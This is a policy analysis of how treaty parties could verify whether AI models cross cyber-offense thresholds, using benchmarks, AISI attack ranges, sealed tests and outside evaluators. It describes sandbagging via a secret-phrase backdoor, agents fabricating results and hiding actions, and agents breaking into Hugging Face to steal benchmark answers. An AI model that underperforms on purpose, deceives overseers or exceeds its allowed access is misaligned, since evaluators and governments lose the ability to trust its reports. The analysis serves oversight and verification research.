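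Detecting a rise would not show what caused it, because a new criminal gang, a law requiring companies to report more attacks, or a free model from a third country could have the same effect. One expert who spoke to Paskov and colleagues suggested using staged releases, in which some customers get a product before others, as natural experiments. This could work for office software but would work poorly for hacking, because a criminal in a country with early access can attack victims anywhere, and criminals elsewhere can buy stolen accounts.

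### How large an obvious uplift would have to be

Larger rises show up much sooner, so noticing a catastrophe does not take 35 months of data. In the table, the time the government waits after the rise varies, while the 35 months of earlier data and the standards of proof stay the same.

| Wait after the rise | Smallest rise it would reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 35 months | 10% |
| 12 months | 14% |
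| 3 months | 25% |
| 1 month | 43% |

These are rises in all incidents, so attacks by novices would have to grow by a much larger percentage. If novices caused 200 of the 1,000 monthly incidents, their attacks would have to more than triple for the government to detect the change within a month. Novice attacks would have to increase by half to raise the total by even 10%.

An 18-point uplift like RAND's could fall on either side of these limits. Suppose every novice used the new model and made as many attempts as before. If their success rate rose from 10% to 28%, their 200 incidents would become 560, and the total would rise by 36%. The government would reliably detect that within two months. If their success rate rose from 40% to 58%, their 200 incidents would become only 290, and the total would rise by 9%, which would take more than three years to detect. Researchers therefore can't use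 an uplift trial to predict the effect on crime unless they also know how often real novices already succeed.

A government could notice a change sooner by counting only attacks that show signs of AI. If those rose from 5 a month to 50, analysts would see it immediately, even if total attacks grew by just 4.5%. Britain's cyber agency probably used such a count to report a rise within three months. But that count measures the use of AI, and Artex can run on almost any language model.

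Severe damage would also be obvious, but novices might not be the cause. In 2017, years before ChatGPT, a Russian military unit released the NotPetya malware, which spread to more than 100 countries and caused at least $10 billion in damage, according to the Global Initiative.

Even if attacks by beginners clearly tripled, the rise would fit every strong model released in the same quarter, whether American or Chinese.

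## Tests run by developers and government institutes

AI developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold by giving it hacking tasks, usually before release, and counting how many it completes. They don't wait for crime figures or CVE records. Some also let a government institute test the model. These tests measure one named model and record its failures as well as its successes, but a treaty party that isn't involved in the testing sees only what the testers publish.

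### Benchmarks and simulated networks

The simplest cyber test is a capture-the-flag challenge. Testers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model passes if it returns the string. A program can check the answer, so testers can repeat the challenge as often as they like. A benchmark is a fixed set of these challenges.

Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, but a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether a model can carry out the whole sequence, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must find its own way through.

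Benchmarks quickly become outdated. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the model may have learned about some of the older ones in training. Under a treaty that used the original benchmark, states could not have distinguished Astra from any stronger model.

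The choice of test can also decide the result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside evaluator's results on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on the challenges labelled easy and 39% on the hard ones, and it solved none of the elite ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14% on the easy challenges and 17% on the hard ones. That small difference may be chance, but it suggests that the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Negotiators would therefore have to agree on the tasks as well as the pass mark.

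### What the AI Security Institute found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, sometimes before release. In April 2026 it published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately built a route through it for attackers.

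By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published the first results from the hardest in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Results published | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
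|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 runs |
| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs |

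Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. This time AISI planted no attack route, so the models had to find one that the builders had missed. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

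GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the figures do not describe what an ordinary customer could do.

The number of runs matters if a threshold specifies a success rate. Mythos Preview's April result on The Last Ones, three successes in ten attempts, is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, at 95% confidence. If a treaty had set the threshold at 50%, the parties could not have told whether the model had crossed it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts at Zero Energy, which implies a true rate of at least 74%, so it would clearly have crossed the same threshold on that test.

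OpenAI had already presented GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as the first model to reach the company's Critical cyber threshold (Mathrubhumi, 2026). It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November. AISI's results support both ratings, because a model can meet OpenAI's definition by devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

The two ratings were about eleven weeks apart, and OpenAI released a more capable model before AISI published its report. If a treaty party had waited for AISI to confirm the first crossing, OpenAI would already have finished and launched the successor that a halt was supposed to prevent.

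### Why Beijing could not check the result

Chinese officials would need GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards to repeat the test, because the public version would refuse much of the work. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving prohibited cyber assistance. OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, and it would be unlikely to approve a Chinese state laboratory.

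AISI published a technical report on Zero Energy, so Chinese engineers could build a similar network and test Chinese models on it. That would help Beijing judge how difficult the test was, but it would not confirm that GPT-6.2 Astra had passed or that nobody had helped it. Beijing would also have reason to doubt the testers' independence, since the National Cyber Security Centre belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

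If crossing a threshold would stop an American company from training, Beijing would have more reason to believe AISI when it reported a crossing than when it reported none. Neither the company nor a government allied with Washington would have much reason to invent a crossing. A finding of "not crossed" would let the company continue, so Beijing could not accept it on trust. The motives are different today because a Critical rating does not lead to a halt, and a developer may gain customers by showing how powerful its model is.

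The US government has less published information about Chinese models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper by Jackson, Raman and colleagues, reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither published safety frameworks nor committed to publishing them. Two other Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, had committed to publishing frameworks but had not yet done so. American officials therefore had no Chinese equivalent of the Critical rating to assess.

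### How a score can be too low

To find out what a model can do, testers have to give it suitable instructions, good tools and enough time. In April AISI limited each run on its ranges to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so AISI expected a higher limit to produce better results.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy may partly reflect such limits. AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, although an internal model did most of the work, so a government that read Sol's score as proof that it was harmless would have been badly mistaken.

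Testers can miss a dangerous model if they make only a few attempts with it. A model that breaks into a network in 10% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and testers might then report a score of zero. An attacker who made ten attempts with the same model would have a 65% chance of getting in. Testers would need about 30 attempts to reduce the chance of missing such a model to 4%.

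Jackson and colleagues add that tests often underestimate what determined attackers could do by combining a model with existing hacking tools. A skilled user can also help when a model gets stuck. AISI's ranges measure what a model does alone, which suits a threshold for autonomous attack but could understate the danger from an expert working with the same model.

A developer bound by a treaty could deliberately lower its model's score. It could train the model to fail hacking tasks unless the prompt contained a secret phrase, then give outside testers the model without the phrase. Testers who had the weights could briefly train the model on hacking tasks to see whether its ability returned, but those who could only send it questions would be much less able to detect the deception.

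A model might also hide its ability without instructions from its developer. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions. In some of them, agents fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. A model that can deceive its users could probably also fail a test on purpose, although these agents were not hiding their ability from a treaty inspector.

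### How a score can be too high

No staff watched for intruders or responded to them in these tests, although Zero Energy had automatic security controls. In April, a model could also set off any number of alarms without penalty. AISI's results therefore do not show whether a model could avoid detection by a company that was watching for intruders. The simulated network was also smaller than most corporate networks, which gave the models fewer ways in but fewer systems to get through.

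A setup error gave the models another advantage on Zero Energy. They had no passwords, but at the start they could reach more of the internal systems than AISI had intended, as if they were attackers who already had a foothold. The next version will test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately. Until then, the result is better evidence that the Astra models can take over a network from within than that they can get through its outer defences.

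Testers can also give a model a head start by reusing a network without restoring it. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on progress that a different model had left in the target system. A tester who missed this could credit one model with the other's work.

Cheating can also inflate scores. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to ExploitGym, and a score based on stolen answers would have overstated their skill at the set tasks. But the theft itself took considerable hacking skill, so evaluators would have needed to read the logs to interpret a high score. AISI kept Zero Energy disconnected from the internet.

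AISI regards its December results as "a floor, not a ceiling", although the test had no defenders and contained a setup error. That is reasonable for the models' performance on this kind of network, since more money or better prompts could only help. The results don't support the same claim about a bank with an alert security team, because AISI has not tested that.

For a treaty party, deliberately low scores are a greater problem than the absence of defenders in AISI's testing. Readers of AISI's report can see that there were no defenders and decide how much to discount the result. But a developer that made only a half-hearted attempt to find its model's limits could publish a report that looked just as thorough.

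### From a score to a threshold

Even an accurate score has to be compared with a threshold. Besides the vague wording and inconsistent baselines that make developers' thresholds hard to compare, Jackson and colleagues identify three problems:

- **Novelty.** The thresholds concentrate on spectacular new attacks and may miss AI's effect on common ones, such as phishing.
- **Fixed cut-offs.** They treat a model as risky above a line and safe below it, with no estimate of how likely harm is on either side.
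- **Scope.** They often leave unclear whether the test covers the model alone or the model together with its tools and a skilled user.

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues gave complete takeover of a fully patched, well-protected network as an example of an unlikely event. Ten months later, GPT-6.2 Astra came close to doing that in every run on Zero Energy. The researchers' warning about ordinary attacks has held up better, since attackers who used Artex in the autumn needed no new weaknesses.

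Their alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. For phishing, it might estimate losses from how convincing an AI's messages are, how often criminals use them and how many a spam filter stops. New evidence about any of these would change the estimate.

Such a model could help a government think about risk, but it would be hard to put in a treaty because a halt needs a yes-or-no trigger and each party could choose probabilities that suited it. A success rate on an agreed network would be cruder but easier to check. A few developers have used numerical thresholds. Magic, an American AI company, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI's first framework proposed a doubling of productivity on important cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped that threshold, and Jackson and colleagues could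 not establish why.

### Testing a rival's models without its help

A state can test any openly downloadable model without the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 that METR published in February and March 2025 with no company involvement. Testers of a downloadable model can choose the prompts and the budget, remove the safeguards by further training, and repeat the test months later on exactly the same model.

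The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that the gap between American and Chinese models was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks. The best American model it tested solved over 20% more of those tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

Beijing could object that CAISI had chosen tasks or software that favoured American models, and that the Commerce Department also enforces export controls against Chinese companies. These are fair reasons to check the work. Because DeepSeek published the weights, scientists from China or a neutral country could run the same tests and compare the scores. They could not do this for the American models in the comparison that were available only through their developers.

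The more serious limit is that testing a public model gives only a lower bound on what its developer can do. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A foreign government that tested only those companies' public models could have been measuring older or weaker ones.

OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra almost four weeks after saying that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model, which was then internal. A rival that relied on buying access could not have tested the model during those weeks, and the public version would then have refused many of the rival's requests. The model must also have existed for some time before OpenAI finished testing it.

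A few months' lead can make a large difference. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded the faster trend. At the February rate, an internal model four months ahead of the public one could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long.

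Versions of a model that share a name can also differ in capability. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, about a month apart, and only the later one completed Cooling Tower. The improvement on The Last Ones, from three successes to six, is less certain, because a difference that large would occur more than a third of the time even if both versions were equally good. A treaty would need to identify the exact version that testers had examined.

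Suppose CAISI tested DeepSeek's newest public model on a range like Zero Energy and the model failed all 30 runs. The US government would have good evidence that this model had not crossed the threshold, but little evidence about any stronger model that DeepSeek or a Chinese military laboratory was using internally.

### Sealed tests and joint test sites

Scher and Thiergart consider how one state could trust the results of tests on another's models. The testers must have the right model, neither side may learn the other's secrets, and the test must measure what it is supposed to. For secrecy they suggest trusted execution environments, protected areas inside a chip that run only approved code and hide their contents even from the computer's owner. A Chinese test of an American model could then work as follows:

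1. Both governments inspect the test program and agree on it.
2. Chinese testers design the simulated network and hide a flag in it that only they know.
3. The American developer loads its encrypted model into the protected environment. The chip signs a statement containing hashes of the program and the weights, so a different model would produce a different hash.
4. The model attacks the network. The program releases only the flag, if the model finds it, along with the number of attempts and the time taken.
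5. The developer shows that the hash matches the model it is using or training elsewhere.

The network would also have to run inside the protected environment. Otherwise the Chinese testers could record the model's commands and keep any new exploits it wrote. Even a perfectly sealed test would reveal how capable, fast and cheap the American model was, and the Americans would learn from the network's design which defences China considered strong.

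The recovered flag would be good evidence that the model had succeeded. A failure would prove much less, because the developer might have loaded a deliberately weakened model. Matching hashes would help if the tested model also ran a public service that the other side could inspect, but not if the developer kept a stronger internal model and never declared it.

Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this technology soon, but doubt that existing chips could resist an attack by a well-resourced state. They also warn that evaluation methods are too immature to measure many important properties reliably. More secure chips would make a test harder to tamper with, but wouldn't ensure that it measures hacking ability well.

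The two states could instead build a data centre they both trusted and run the tests there. Scher and Thiergart discuss such a site mainly for re-running parts of declared training work, and say it would be difficult to achieve. For a cyber test, the developer would have to bring the model's weights to a building that the rival state had helped design. If the rival copied the weights, it would gain the capability the treaty was meant to limit.

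### Third-party evaluators and the access they need

An independent organisation could test a model and tell both governments only the result. METR already works with non-public models, and in a 2026 account of two security incidents it describes how sensitive different kinds of information are. Published results and access to public models are the least sensitive. Results from private models, their hidden reasoning, and credentials for models without safeguards need more protection. Details of a model's design and training, release dates and internal incidents are the most sensitive.

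Losing credentials for a version of Astra without safeguards would be particularly dangerous, because a thief could immediately use the model for attacks. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR credential for public models and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 in credits. In May other attackers, who may have wanted access to frontier models, searched METR's systems for weaknesses. During the same period METR had accidentally left some sensitive model data exposed through a bug. It found no sign that the attackers had obtained any of the data, and has since strengthened its security. A foreign intelligence service would be harder to keep out than either group.

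After the Hugging Face break-in, METR said outside investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data to understand why agents had misbehaved. For a deeper investigation, it suggested retraining models without parts of that data. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The same access would help settle whether a model had crossed a cyber threshold, but each kind of access would expose different secrets.

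| Access | What it could settle | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | How often it succeeds | Its abilities, and answers that could help train a rival model |
| Read complete transcripts | Whether people helped, and how many attempts failed | Unpublished exploits and hidden reasoning |
| Interview staff | Whether stronger internal models exist | Research plans, and the names of people a spy agency might recruit |
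| Search the training data | Whether the model had seen the test answers or practised failing | The data and methods behind the model |
| Retrain without some of the data | Which training gave the model its hacking skill | Almost the entire training process |

METR received much less than this when it investigated the break-in. METR says two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, concentrating on events between 7 and 13 July. They could not run the internal model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR says the report notes every redaction important to its conclusions.

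METR is also an American organisation, and it depends on American companies for access. Beijing might reasonably prefer a team from several countries, with Chinese members. Such a team's findings would be more credible in China, but American developers would have more reason to withhold transcripts and training data from it.

The interviews might be the most useful part of such an investigation, because an engineer could mention a model that the developer had not declared, and more tests of the declared model could not reveal that the other one exists.
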